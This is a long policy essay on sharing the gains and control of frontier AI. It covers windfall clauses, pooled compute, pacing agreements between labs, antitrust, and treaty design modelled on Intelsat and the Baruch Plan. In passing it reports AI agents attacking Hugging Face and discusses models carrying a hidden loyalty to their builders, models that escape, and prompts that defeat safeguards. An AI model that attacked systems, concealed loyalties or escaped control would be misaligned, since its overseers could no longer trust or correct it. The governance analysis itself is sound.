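Reserved equity pays outsiders more than the windfall clause unless profits are very high. Suppose the clause requires a company to pay out half of its annual profit above $1 trillion. At a profit of exactly $1 trillion, the company owes nothing under the clause, while the 10 per cent equity share pays $100 billion. At $10 trillion, the clause pays $4.5 trillion and the equity pays $1 trillion. In this example, the clause pays more once profits pass $1.25 trillion. A project could promise whichever amount was larger.

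Voluntary limits on profit have a poor record. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and promised any excess to its non-profit parent. By early 2025 it was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract investors, and when it reorganised that October it replaced the cap with ordinary shares. Governments' record on foreign aid is not much better. Dennis and colleagues report that only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN's target of 0.7 per cent of national income in 2023.

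### Why a powerful project would keep its word

The project would make its promises while it needed excluded states not to race it, steal from it or attack it. It would have to keep most of them after it had built AGI, when it might no longer need anything from those states. If it broke them, countries that had planned around the benefits could be worse off than if they had been promised nothing. The project could also demand concessions by threatening to withdraw AI services that their hospitals and ministries relied on. Access can end quickly, as it did for foreign users of Anthropic's best models in June 2026.

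Some excluded states would still be able to enforce the bargain. James Fearon, in Kreps and colleagues' collection, argues that AGI is unlikely to enable a successful first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power, or a perfect defence against one. Nobody could test such a system realistically, and the nuclear power could use decoys or disconnect its weapons from computer networks. If he is right, promises to China or Russia would remain fairly credible. Brazil and Kenya, which have no nuclear deterrent, would have to rely on the project's goodwill. A nuclear power that wrongly believed it was about to lose its deterrent might also attack while it still could.

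Intelsat is a somewhat encouraging precedent. The United States kept its promise to renegotiate the founding agreement, although it expected to lose its dominant position. The new agreement ended COMSAT's management and created an assembly in which each country had one vote. But the United States had reasons to keep its promise, because it still depended on foreign ground stations and wanted goodwill during the Cold War. When this Cold War motive faded and competition grew, rich countries stopped supporting Intelsat as a public body, and it became a private company in 2001.

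Outsiders should therefore get as much as possible before the project becomes powerful. Suppose an excluded state values the full package at *B* and its own chance in a race at *R*. It receives a fraction *a* of the package in advance and believes that the project will deliver the rest with probability *q*. It does better by staying out of the race if

*B*(*a* + (1 − *a*)*q*) > *R*.

If *B* is 50, *R* is 30 and *q* is 40 per cent, a package with no advance payment is worth 20, which is less than *R*, so the state races. If the project pays 40 per cent of *B* in advance, the package is worth 32 and the state stays out. But the state might take the money and buy chips for a secret project. Paying in yearly instalments, each after an inspection, would limit that risk. Members would have to fund the advance themselves, because the project would not yet have profits. An advance of $100 billion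 would add a tenth to the cost of a trillion-dollar training run.

Assets held outside the AI project's host state could secure the later payments. A fund could own mines, power stations and data centres in non-member states, run by managers those states appoint. Location matters because governments can freeze assets held in their own financial systems, as Western governments did in 2022 with about $300 billion of Russia's reserves. A fund that held only shares in the project would give weaker protection, since the host state could refuse to honour them.

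Excluded states could keep using local copies of models if the project cut off access. But nobody could recall those copies, and the states could remove the safeguards, so the project should hand over only older models that have passed tests for dangerous abilities. The states would also need enough chips to run the models, which conflicts with reserving the best chips for members. They would need the right to examine the weights too, since the project could hide a loyalty to itself in every copy. An older model could keep a country's hospitals and tax offices running, but would be little help against a project with a far stronger one.

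A seat on the project's board would give outsiders early warning of a broken promise. The draft's investment threshold for seats excludes states that hold equity they did not pay for. Regional groups could share seats instead, as countries do at the International Monetary Fund. Their representatives could check the accounts and see any plan to cut access. The treaty could also forbid changes to outsiders' guarantees unless most states in good standing agreed. That would prevent members from lawfully weakening the guarantees, but could not stop the project from ignoring the treaty.

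### Money without a vote

Even a generous and reliable payment would leave most of the world without a say in what the project builds. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh separate the claim to benefit from a technology from the right to help govern it, and think both are likely to hold for many advanced technologies. Satisfying one does not satisfy the other, just as a government that paid its citizens well but abolished elections would still be a dictatorship.

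States in good standing have arguably consented by choosing to follow the rules in return for the benefits, but their consent is weak evidence that the arrangement is fair. A state that refused would lose access to AI-related trade and would still face the risk from the project.

MacAskill suspects that only a small coalition is feasible. If he is right, that may justify starting without everyone, but it doesn't justify denying outsiders all power. They could, for example, have the right to demand an independent inspection, or to demand a short pause if a large majority of them believed a model was dangerous. Neither right would let them direct the project or obtain its weights.

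Any such vote would belong to governments, and many of the excluded governments are not democratic, so their citizens could remain unrepresented even if their states had seats. Payments to governments have a similar problem, since a ruler can keep money meant for the whole population. Dennis and colleagues discuss paying individuals directly, but note that people may object to outsiders deciding how to distribute large sums inside a country. A project could partly address this by publishing every payment, so that citizens at least knew what their government had received.

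## Partial consolidation: shared safety research and pooled compute

A joint project asks outsiders to stop training the most advanced models, so it owes them something in return. Under partial consolidation, developers stay separate and share only one input, such as safety research or computing power. Excluded states give up less, and several companies remain able to expose each other's abuses, but a rogue AI could still emerge in several places.

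In the urn example, merging three developers would cut the total risk from about 14 to 5 per cent. To match that without merging, each developer would have to cut its own risk by two-thirds, from 5 to about 1.7 per cent.

The table lists six options, starting with the one that merges developers least.

| What developers share | Who decides | Danger it mainly lowers | Who gains power |
|---|---|---|---|
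| Published safety research | Each developer | Rogue AI | Almost nobody |
| Tests of each other's models | The developer that grants access | Rogue AI | Whoever sets the pass mark |
| Warnings and incident reports | The members of the channel | Misuse and theft | Members, over companies left out |
| Computing power | An allocation committee | Dependence on a few companies | The committee and the machines' owners |
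| Limits on the pace of development | The companies or a regulator | Haste | Whoever sets the limit |
| The first stage of training | A single project | Haste | The project |

### Research and joint tests

Some safety research is easy to share because rivals can use it without learning how to build a stronger model. In July 2025, for example, more than 40 researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere urged developers to keep models' written reasoning readable, so that people can check it for signs of misbehaviour.

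Other safety findings also speed up AI development. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published a way to train AI on people's judgements about which of two results is better. They wanted AI to pursue goals that are hard to write down, but the method later helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT. Some findings are too dangerous to publish. For example, a collection of prompts that defeat a model's safeguards helps criminals as well as the companies trying to repair those safeguards.

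In mid-2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models after relaxing some safeguards. Anthropic found that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were much more willing than Anthropic's models to help with simulated misuse, such as planning a terrorist attack. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models declined up to 70 per cent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while OpenAI's reasoning models answered more of them and made more errors. The results were useful, but neither company could delay the other's next release, and OpenAI launched GPT-5 before the results were published. Each company also relied on the other's goodwill for access. That August Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to its models for breaching its terms, though it said it would still allow safety tests.

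Governments have also pooled their testing. A network of AI safety institutes, with members including the United States, Britain, Japan and Kenya, published the results of its third joint exercise in July 2025. The institutes tested how AI agents handled sensitive data, fraud and hacking tasks in several languages. They learned most about testing methods, finding that small choices such as the number of attempts could change an agent's score. These lessons make later tests easier to compare, but the network has no power to stop a model.

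If joint tests did decide which models could be released, the companies that wrote the tests would gain power over their competitors. *The “Safety” Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, warns that a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model passes it. A public institute with no product to sell should therefore set the threshold.

Suppose shared research and tests reduced each developer's risk from 5 to 4 per cent. The combined risk for three developers would fall from about 14 to 11.5 per cent, about three-tenths of the reduction a merger would achieve. This is worth having, especially because sharing research and tests concentrates so little power.

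### A private channel for warnings

Companies can share more sensitive findings in private. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to do so. The members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The agreement lets them share information about flaws in models, threats to models and dangerous capabilities, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). A company may use this information to improve its safeguards, tests and security, but not for general product development.

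According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members shared information in the first year about security flaws, prompts that defeat safeguards, and improved safety procedures. They also used the channel to develop test data for questions in biology and cybersecurity that have both harmless and harmful uses. The Forum says its members' models became safer as a result, but it gives no figures outsiders could check.

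The channel also protects the members' business. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have used the Forum to share information about rivals that copy their models by training on the models' answers, according to City AM's *US AI firms team up to avoid another Deepseek moment*. This copying is a safety concern because a copy may lack the original's safeguards. But preventing it helps the largest companies keep their lead, and they decide whom to admit to the Forum. The Forum plans to try sharing with other leading developers.

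The Forum distinguishes voluntary sharing from legally required incident reports. It argues that companies will share less if telling their peers about a near miss means they must also report it to a regulator. This is a fair point, but voluntary sharing lets each company decide which near misses to disclose. Reporting serious incidents should be a legal duty, and California has required large developers to report them to the state since January 2026.

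Neither system works if a warning doesn't reach the right people inside the company, as with the message board that an OpenAI team noticed weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

Cooperation between the companies has since increased. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reported in September that the three companies had been working together for several weeks. International Business Times' *AI Giants Saying AI Is Moving Too Fast* (2026) reported that they had also discussed a new safety body.

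### Who gets time on shared computers

Pooled compute mainly changes who can do AI research. It does not reduce the number of leading developers, and it could add one.

EuroHPC, the EU's partnership for supercomputers, divides the time on each machine among those who paid for it. The EU typically pays up to half the cost of the largest machines and receives a matching share of the time, and the countries that paid the rest allocate their own shares. For the EU's share, researchers submit proposals and outside experts rank them on scientific merit, expected impact and feasibility. Companies working on AI can use a quicker route, which offers beginners up to 5,000 chip-hours and more experienced users up to 50,000. Larger awards need a fuller review.

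The International Computing and AI Network (ICAIN), a Swiss initiative, pools computing power, data and staff from partners in several countries without building one central laboratory. According to ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), ICAIN supports projects in areas such as climate, farming, health and humanitarian aid.

The American scheme has far more money. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025, combines the Energy Department's laboratories and computers with those of universities and companies to speed up science. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported that by July 2026 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion and chosen 278 projects from over 5,000 applications.

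| Scheme | Who chooses the users | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| EuroHPC | Expert reviewers for the EU's share, national bodies for the rest | About 24,000 chips in JUPITER, which opened in 2025 |
| EU AI gigafactories | Private partners for much of the time, under the EU's plans | About 100,000 chips each |
| ICAIN | Its partners | No large machine of its own |
| Genesis Mission | Federal agencies | A planned machine with 100,000 chips |
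| xAI's Colossus, a private cluster | xAI | About 200,000 chips in 2025 |

The gap is wider for individual users than for whole machines. Colossus, at its 2025 size, could supply an award of 50,000 chip-hours in 15 minutes. At the speed that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues assume for an H100, that award provides about 1.7 × 10^23 FLOP, a sixth of MAGIC's limit on outside training. Awards of this size do not create new frontier developers. But a user with all of JUPITER, whose chips are comparable, could exceed MAGIC's limit in a training run of about 12 hours. The people who decide how much of the machine one user gets should therefore know that their decisions also serve as a safety control.

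The people who allocate pooled compute hold a good deal of power over researchers. They can favour their allies, reject a critic's request or end a project halfway through, and a researcher who cannot afford private chips has no other source of compute. Mother Jones criticises the Genesis Mission on similar grounds. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and other companies have promised it more than $2.4 billion, while the administration has cut other public funding for science. The magazine also notes that Trump gave national medals to technology executives who had contributed to him or to Republican causes.

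A fairer scheme would publish its decisions, allow appeals and allocate some computing time by lottery among proposals that pass expert review. It could also reserve time for outsiders who test models for dangerous behaviour or secret loyalties, which would be the main safety benefit of pooled compute. The remaining time would preserve very little of the gain from having few developers, though it would give more people outside the companies the skills to check them.

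### Agreeing to slow down

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,324 signatures, according to Willison (2026), including those of Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow automated AI development. The blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* points out that they wanted the ability to slow down later, not an immediate slowdown.

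If companies agreed to slow down, each would have a reason to cheat. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma in game theory. Suppose each of two companies values the possible outcomes like this.

| | The other company paces | The other company races |
|---|---|---|
| This company paces | 3 | 0 |
| This company races | 4 | 1 |

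Each company gets one point more by racing than by pacing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1 point each, although they would get 3 each if both paced. A fine of 2 points would deter cheating if the chance of catching it were above 50 per cent, because the expected fine would then exceed the one-point gain.

These values depend on how dangerous a company thinks its own racing is. If the risk lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 2, each company does best by pacing as long as it expects the other to pace. Each then needs reassurance about the other more than a threat of punishment, and inspectors who could confirm that a rival had slowed down might be enough.

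Anthropic has tried a small slowdown alone, delaying the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei called this a very substantial delay when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). If a rival is three months behind and keeps working at the same speed, it closes nearly half the gap in six weeks.

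Outsiders cannot confirm how long the delay is. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that only Anthropic knew the original date and that it alone will decide when its security is good enough. The blogger still believes there was some delay, because the company also disclosed one in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

#### Competition law

An agreement between companies to slow down could be illegal in the United States. The Sherman Act, the country's main competition law, forbids unreasonable agreements between competitors. Courts condemn plain agreements to fix prices or limit output regardless of any benefits, but they treat other forms of cooperation more leniently, weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that much depends on the form of the agreement. A joint promise to slow down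 looks like a limit on output, but a court would view joint investment in safety research very differently if each company set its own timetable.

Safety is a weak defence in an antitrust case. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had stopped its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the Court rejected the argument that competition was harmful. Companies can register joint research under another law to reduce the damages they could owe, but Holland & Knight describes this protection as partial.

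Companies can also use a shared safety standard as an excuse to do no better. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* cites a European case in which carmakers worked together on cleaner exhausts and then agreed not to clean them more than the law required. They were fined about $1 billion.

AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026). Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission, fears that an exemption combined with regulation would protect the largest companies from competition, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, which also reports a Justice Department official's offer to meet any developer with a specific concern. It adds that a 2014 government policy on sharing information about cyber threats is a good model for exchanging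 technical warnings, but does not necessarily cover release dates or the pace of development. Most of the specialists consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. Alleged coordination between leading AI developers to slow progress has already led to a lawsuit, according to The Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026).

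A law that applied to every developer would avoid most of this problem and remove much of the reason to defect. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei's proposal would make a company wait about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to improve later ones. Anthropic has adopted a voluntary 14-day version that exempts safety work. A regulator would set the pacing thresholds, which is safer than letting the companies set them. But a President who controlled that regulator could use it to hold back every company except a favoured one.

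#### A common speed limit

An agreed limit also needs a common measure. On 22 November 2026 Pachocki proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual next token, log-perplexity is the average of −ln *p* over the text, and lower values mean better predictions.

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports OpenAI's own figures for log-perplexity, which fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a model that began to solve open problems in mathematics. The typical probability given to the right token therefore rose from about 37 to 47 per cent. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a log-perplexity of around 0.68 to 0.70, or a probability of about 50 per cent. He wants developers to agree on a minimum log-perplexity and stay above it until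 they have better ways to understand and monitor their models.

Companies cut text into tokens differently, so their scores are hard to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, and −ln *p* adds up to 800 for each. A company that cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens reports 0.80 per token, while a company that cuts it into 1,250 reports 0.64 and appears to have broken the limit. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, makes this objection and says that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Dividing by the number of characters instead would solve this problem. The companies would still need to test their models on the same secret text, whereas OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code.

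Even a perfect agreement between American companies would gain only limited time, since Amodei says their models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would require many years of slower progress, and so probably an agreement with China.

Enforced pacing could provide most of a merger's protection against rushed domestic AI development, but it would not reduce the number of teams that could make a mistake or sites that a thief could attack.

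### One project for the first stage of training

The most ambitious form of partial consolidation comes from the discussion of Hadshar and Davidson's note. A single Western project would do all the pre-training, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. The project would also test the models for catastrophic risks. More than five companies would then adapt the models, build products and compete for customers.

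The project could do nothing else, which would rule out selling services, charging monopoly prices and using its AI for lobbying. Outsiders would monitor it closely. No other Western developer could increase its pre-training compute, so the project would have no Western rival to race. The proposal leaves open whether anyone could enforce these limits.

The proposal has become harder to defend as developers have shifted effort to later training. The companies would do this training after the project had finished its safety tests, and they could race each other at it. One form of it is reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that reinforcement learning alone had raised one model's score in a mathematics competition from 15.6 to 71 per cent. It later reported spending about $294,000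 on reinforcement learning and other later training for its R1 models, compared with roughly $6 million for the model they were built on.

Developers disagree about which stage of training matters more for safety. Pachocki believes surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction, which would favour controlling pre-training. But he also accepts that step-by-step reasoning makes a model more capable without improving its perplexity. Anthropic chose to delay pre-training, whereas OpenAI paused reinforcement learning after the attack on Hugging Face.

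The answer decides whether the proposal would make a rogue AI less likely. Suppose each pre-training effort carries a risk *a* and each company's later training carries a risk *b*. With *m* separate developers, the total is roughly *m*(*a* + *b*). With one pre-training project and *k* companies, it is roughly *a* + *kb*. If *k* is larger than *m*, the second arrangement is safer only when

*a*/(*a* + *b*) > (*k* − *m*)/(*k* − 1).

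Replacing three developers with six companies lowers total risk only if pre-training accounts for more than 60 per cent of the risk from a complete development effort. The table uses the earlier figure of 5 per cent for that risk, which gives a total of about 14 per cent for three separate developers.

| Share of the risk that comes from pre-training | Total risk with one project and six companies |
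|---|---|
| 80% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 16.2% |
| 20% | 22.5% |

These totals are probably too high, because companies that start from the same model would tend to fail in the same ways. But they show that the proposal could increase the danger it is meant to reduce. A second safety test after reinforcement learning would help, and so would a limit on how much later training a company could do without permission. Either change would give the project or a regulator more authority and bring the arrangement closer to full consolidation.

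The proposal also protects less against a power grab than it appears to. It lets the project train agents for AI research, so its leaders would have some of the most powerful AI in the world before anyone else, despite the limits on what they could sell. If the original model were secretly loyal to someone, that loyalty could also pass into every company's products.

Six competing companies would have good reason to look for such a loyalty, but they would need the weights to search well, and every company that held them would add to the risk of a leak. The project could keep the weights and let companies train models on its servers, but it would then see every company's plans and could cut off any company's access. An independent operator would be a better choice to run those servers. It would have a duty to treat all the companies alike and would provide a guarded room where their auditors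 could examine the weights.

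## How a joint project could begin, change and end

Companies can share research or servers without their governments giving up much. But a full joint project needs the United States, whose companies lead the field, to accept foreign votes and put half the computing power abroad. In the plan he wrote for Forethought, MacAskill gives several reasons why the United States might agree.

### Why the leading state would join

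Some of the reasons for the United States to choose a joint project are inducements. Other countries would pay part of the cost. Their researchers might be reluctant to help build an AGI that left the United States wholly dominant, and some of the best American researchers might prefer a joint project to a purely national one. The allies could also give the project priority for advanced chips, agree to sell the best ones only to it, and persuade TSMC and ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines, to expand production.

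Sharing the cost is a weaker incentive than it looks, because the United States would also share the profit. With 52 per cent of the equity, it would gain financially only if the joint project made more than 1/0.52, or about 1.9 times, the profit the United States could make alone. Allied chips and talent might raise the joint project's value that much. Otherwise, the allies would have to make going alone less attractive.

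Allies could threaten to withhold chips and lithography machines or close their markets, as they could after a seizure. They could also threaten to start a rival project, which MacAskill calls an "Airbus for AGI" after the European aircraft maker. Or they could buy as many chips as possible and declare that they would use them only in a joint project. This last option would add no new developer to the race. MacAskill thinks the threats might not need to be very credible, since the United States would still control most decisions.

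Much depends on whether governments believe AGI is near. If American leaders regard AI as another technology like electricity or the internet, sharing costs matters more, and few people would believe that the Netherlands would sacrifice its largest technology company over AI. If governments expect AI to improve explosively within a few years, allies have reason to fear losing all their power, so threats of an embargo become more believable. Threatening to start a rival project becomes less effective, because the project would need years to become a serious threat. During the Intelsat talks, European governments considered threatening to build their own satellite system but realised that their technology was too far behind.

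MacAskill thinks a joint project is more likely if leaders expect an explosion in AI progress, and suggests making them more aware of the possibility. This could backfire, because the same belief makes sole control more valuable. Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar* reports that Clayton, who coordinates American AI policy, has said "the risk of not being first is high". ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* quotes the head of the Pentagon's AI office as wanting "sovereign Super Intelligence" for "decisive military superiority". Both men take AI very seriously, but neither statement suggests a willingness to share it.

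The allies would therefore do better to organise before the United States decides. MacAskill wants them to form a coalition before bargaining with the United States. Doing this in the Intelsat talks strengthened the Europeans' position and sped up the negotiations.

### The Baruch Plan and the problem of going first

Governments that want a deal can still fail to agree on the order of its steps. In June 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs. Bernard Baruch, its representative on a new UN commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage all dangerous nuclear work, from uranium mining onwards. The authority would inspect every country, and no great power could use its Security Council veto to protect a state that broke the rules. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working.

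Five days later the Soviet Union proposed the reverse order. Under its plan, which kept the veto, states would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and negotiate the controls separately.

Each side asked the other to take the first risk. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its mines and factories and stop its bomb programme while the United States still had bombs. The Soviet Union would also have lost its veto in a body where most members sided with Washington. The Soviet plan would have required the United States to destroy its bombs without being able to check whether anyone else was building them.

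At the end of December the commission backed the main American ideas by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The Soviet Union formally vetoed the plan in the Security Council in 1948, when it had already nearly failed, and first tested a bomb in 1949. A better sequence of steps might not have saved the plan, because Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945 and may never have intended to stop.

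A joint AI project has a similar problem. If the ban on outside training starts first, the allies give up their own programmes while the United States still holds the models and most of the chips. If the United States shares control first, another state might take what it learns and race in secret. MacAskill's draft treaty doesn't specify which comes first.

Exchanging concessions in small steps can reduce the risk of being cheated. If each side has to give up something worth 100, whoever goes first could lose all 100, but if they alternate in ten equal steps, the first mover risks only 10 at a time. Governments can divide chip deliveries and inspections this way, but they can't divide a decisive lead, so the exchange has to finish before anyone trains a model that could provide one. The members could register their chips, move half of the project's compute abroad, test the shutdown controls,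 and only then ban outside training and begin the largest run.

The United States could also give up its veto over enforcement in steps, first for inspections, which do little harm if they turn out to be unnecessary, and later for penalties. Both changes should take effect before the largest training run, because the United States would have less reason to accept them afterwards.

Nuclear history is an imperfect guide to AI. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026), the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons criticises how the comparison has shaped American policy. In 2024 a commission advising Congress recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race for advanced AI, and in 2025 the Energy Secretary called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons accepts that the comparison helps show the danger of giving one person enormous responsibility. But a president who launches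 a missile causes the harm directly. Nuclear weapons have no real equivalent of a company releasing a model to the public, which may cause harm through what millions of users later do with it.

Two other differences affect the bargaining. The American government owned its bombs, but private companies own the leading AI models, so Washington would need contracts or new laws before it could share the models. The United States also already had the bomb in 1946, while nobody has AGI by MacAskill's definition, so the leading state could still accept limits without giving up something it has.

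### How Intelsat's terms changed

MacAskill would make agreement easier by starting with an interim treaty and postponing part of the agreement. The treaty would be replaced no later than five years after AGI is developed or in 2045, whichever comes first. He took the idea of an interim treaty from Intelsat.

The 1964 agreement gave the United States most of the votes, but required it to convene talks on permanent terms. The first conference met in February 1969. The talks stalled over competing proposals until Japan and Australia suggested a compromise, and the members agreed on a text in May 1971. The new terms took effect in February 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 per cent and phased out COMSAT as manager by 1979.

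Forethought's history explains why the United States accepted this. Everyone expected the American technological lead to shrink, so the United States tried to make the interim period as long as possible and use its votes on the early decisions it cared about most, especially the type of satellite. It valued later influence less. The Europeans accepted a weak position at first because they expected to be stronger when the talks reopened.

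With AGI, those expectations could reverse. If the American lead grows during the interim period, the allies will be weaker when the talks begin, and Forethought accepts that the United States may then be less willing to trade away its later influence. Five years is also a long time if AI can speed up its own development. If AGI arrived in 2030, the interim terms could last until 2035, but the project might gain a decisive lead in the first few months.

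The draft treaty makes delay easy. A state that influenced the expert committee that decides whether AGI has arrived could postpone the start of the five-year period for agreeing new terms. The draft also has no rule for what happens if the members miss the deadline. If the old terms simply continue, the United States can keep its majority by refusing every proposal.

A deferred renegotiation could work if the new terms took effect automatically. The treaty could cut the American vote to 40 per cent on a fixed date unless the members agreed on something else. The United States would then lose its majority in ordinary decisions but could still block major ones. The date should come before the largest training run. The cut could also depend on a measurable event, such as the first model that does half of the project's research. Outside evaluators would decide whether that had happened. The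 allies would still need the keys and shutdown controls to enforce the change.

A riskier term to copy is the procedure in Intelsat's permanent agreement for approving separate regional satellite systems, which the interim agreement had ruled out. Intelsat then faced competition from regional and national systems, and from fibre-optic cables in the 1990s. Its members privatised it in 2001. This turned out fairly well for satellites, because customers had other ways to make a call. If members of an AI project demanded the same freedom to build separate systems, they would bring back the race that the project was meant to end.

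### Leaving, expiring and dissolving

MacAskill's draft has no clause on leaving the project. If leaving were easy, a member could learn the project's methods and then use them alone. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a party leave on three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006. But a ban on leaving would trap members in a project that one of them had taken over.

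As a compromise, members could be allowed to leave but keep some of their duties. A departing state would immediately lose access to the models, and the project's chips on its territory would stop running. For another two years, it would still have to obey the limit on training and accept inspections. These rules matter most for the United States, because its departure would put half of the project's chips outside the treaty.

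A departure also changes the power of those who stay. Under MacAskill's founders' condition, two-thirds of the nine founders must agree to major decisions. He doesn't say whether the required number falls when a founder leaves.

| Founders remaining | Allies the United States needs if six must always agree | Allies it needs if two-thirds of those remaining must agree |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 5 |
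| 8 | 5 | 5 |
| 7 | 5 | 4 |
| 6 | 5, which is all of them | 3 |
| 5 | No major decision is possible | 3 |

If the required number falls when founders leave, the United States could gain power by pressuring its most critical partners to go. If it doesn't fall, four departures would paralyse the project. It would be better to admit a replacement founder, chosen by the remaining allies, before each departure takes effect. The project would also have to re-encrypt the weights under a new key, because the departing founder's share of the old key would still help to unlock any copy encrypted with it.

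Expiry dates would force members to renew their consent, but if the whole treaty ended on one day, every state would prepare to start racing as soon as it expired. The treaty could avoid this by ending its provisions at different times. The project's permission to train stronger models could lapse every two years unless two-thirds of the members renewed it, while the ban on outside training would last two years longer. Nobody could then gain an immediate advantage by letting the project lapse.

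The hardest question in dissolving the project is who keeps the weights. The draft treaty makes the project the owner of its models but doesn't say who owns them if the project is dissolved. CERN's convention makes the host state responsible for winding up the laboratory and divides any surplus among the members according to their contributions. That works for buildings and money, but in an AI project hosted by the United States, it would put the American government in charge of the weights at the moment the other members lost their votes.

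| What could happen to the weights | If the model might be misaligned | If someone might seize power |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone deletes them | Safest, if no copy survives | Anyone who secretly kept a copy would have the only one |
| The founders lock them away under a shared key | Safe while the model stays off | Six founders could agree to reopen them |
| Each founder gets a copy | Nine places where it could escape | No state has a monopoly, but each government gains a powerful tool |
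| One company buys them | One place where it could escape | The buyer gains everything the project had |

If the project ends, locking away the weights of the most advanced models seems the least bad choice, because nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted. The founders would have to agree on this at the start, along with who pays for the guards. Otherwise, the company that runs the models would still have its working copies when a legal dispute began.

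### Where governments stand in late 2026

No government appears to have proposed a joint project to build frontier AI, and none of the main diplomatic initiatives of late 2026 would create one.

In October 2026 President Trump set up the Super Intelligence Force, using his preferred name for AI, under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that it will not act as a research laboratory. It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and the government's role. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported on 16 October that it had begun, so its report should arrive by about mid-February 2027, though the administration can extend the work. Officials cited by Hindustan Times said its charter leaves companies mainly responsible for managing risk. A joint project would require far more government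 involvement than this.

Trump's party lost ground in the November midterm elections, but this does little to make a joint project more likely. The President negotiates treaties, and the Senate can approve one only with a two-thirds majority, which would take votes from both parties. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Trump as opposing "any form of globalist regulation". Some of his opponents want to stop frontier development altogether. Democratic Representative Yassamin Ansari, for example, has called for a pause and a ban on superintelligence.

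The United States and China are holding talks about avoiding AI accidents, not about a joint project. In September they set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the two countries should also use the talks to share good practice in testing models, Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports. After Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement included this agreement.

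The rivalry over chips continues. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States restricted remote access to some advanced chips and servers, and China objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). An incident channel can work between governments that distrust each other this much, but China would need much stronger assurances before giving up its own frontier training for a project in which the United States held most of the votes.

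Britain is seeking a broader agreement through the G20, the group of the world's largest economies, whose presidency it takes over from the United States in December. On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that controlling AI would be his main goal for the year, according to the Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He wants the members to sign a "Manchester compact" at a summit in November 2027. His principles include human control and independent checks on developers, and he accepts that safety measures can't wait for the summit, according to Mediafax's *Premierul britanic avertizează că inteligența artificială ar putea scăpa de sub controlul*.

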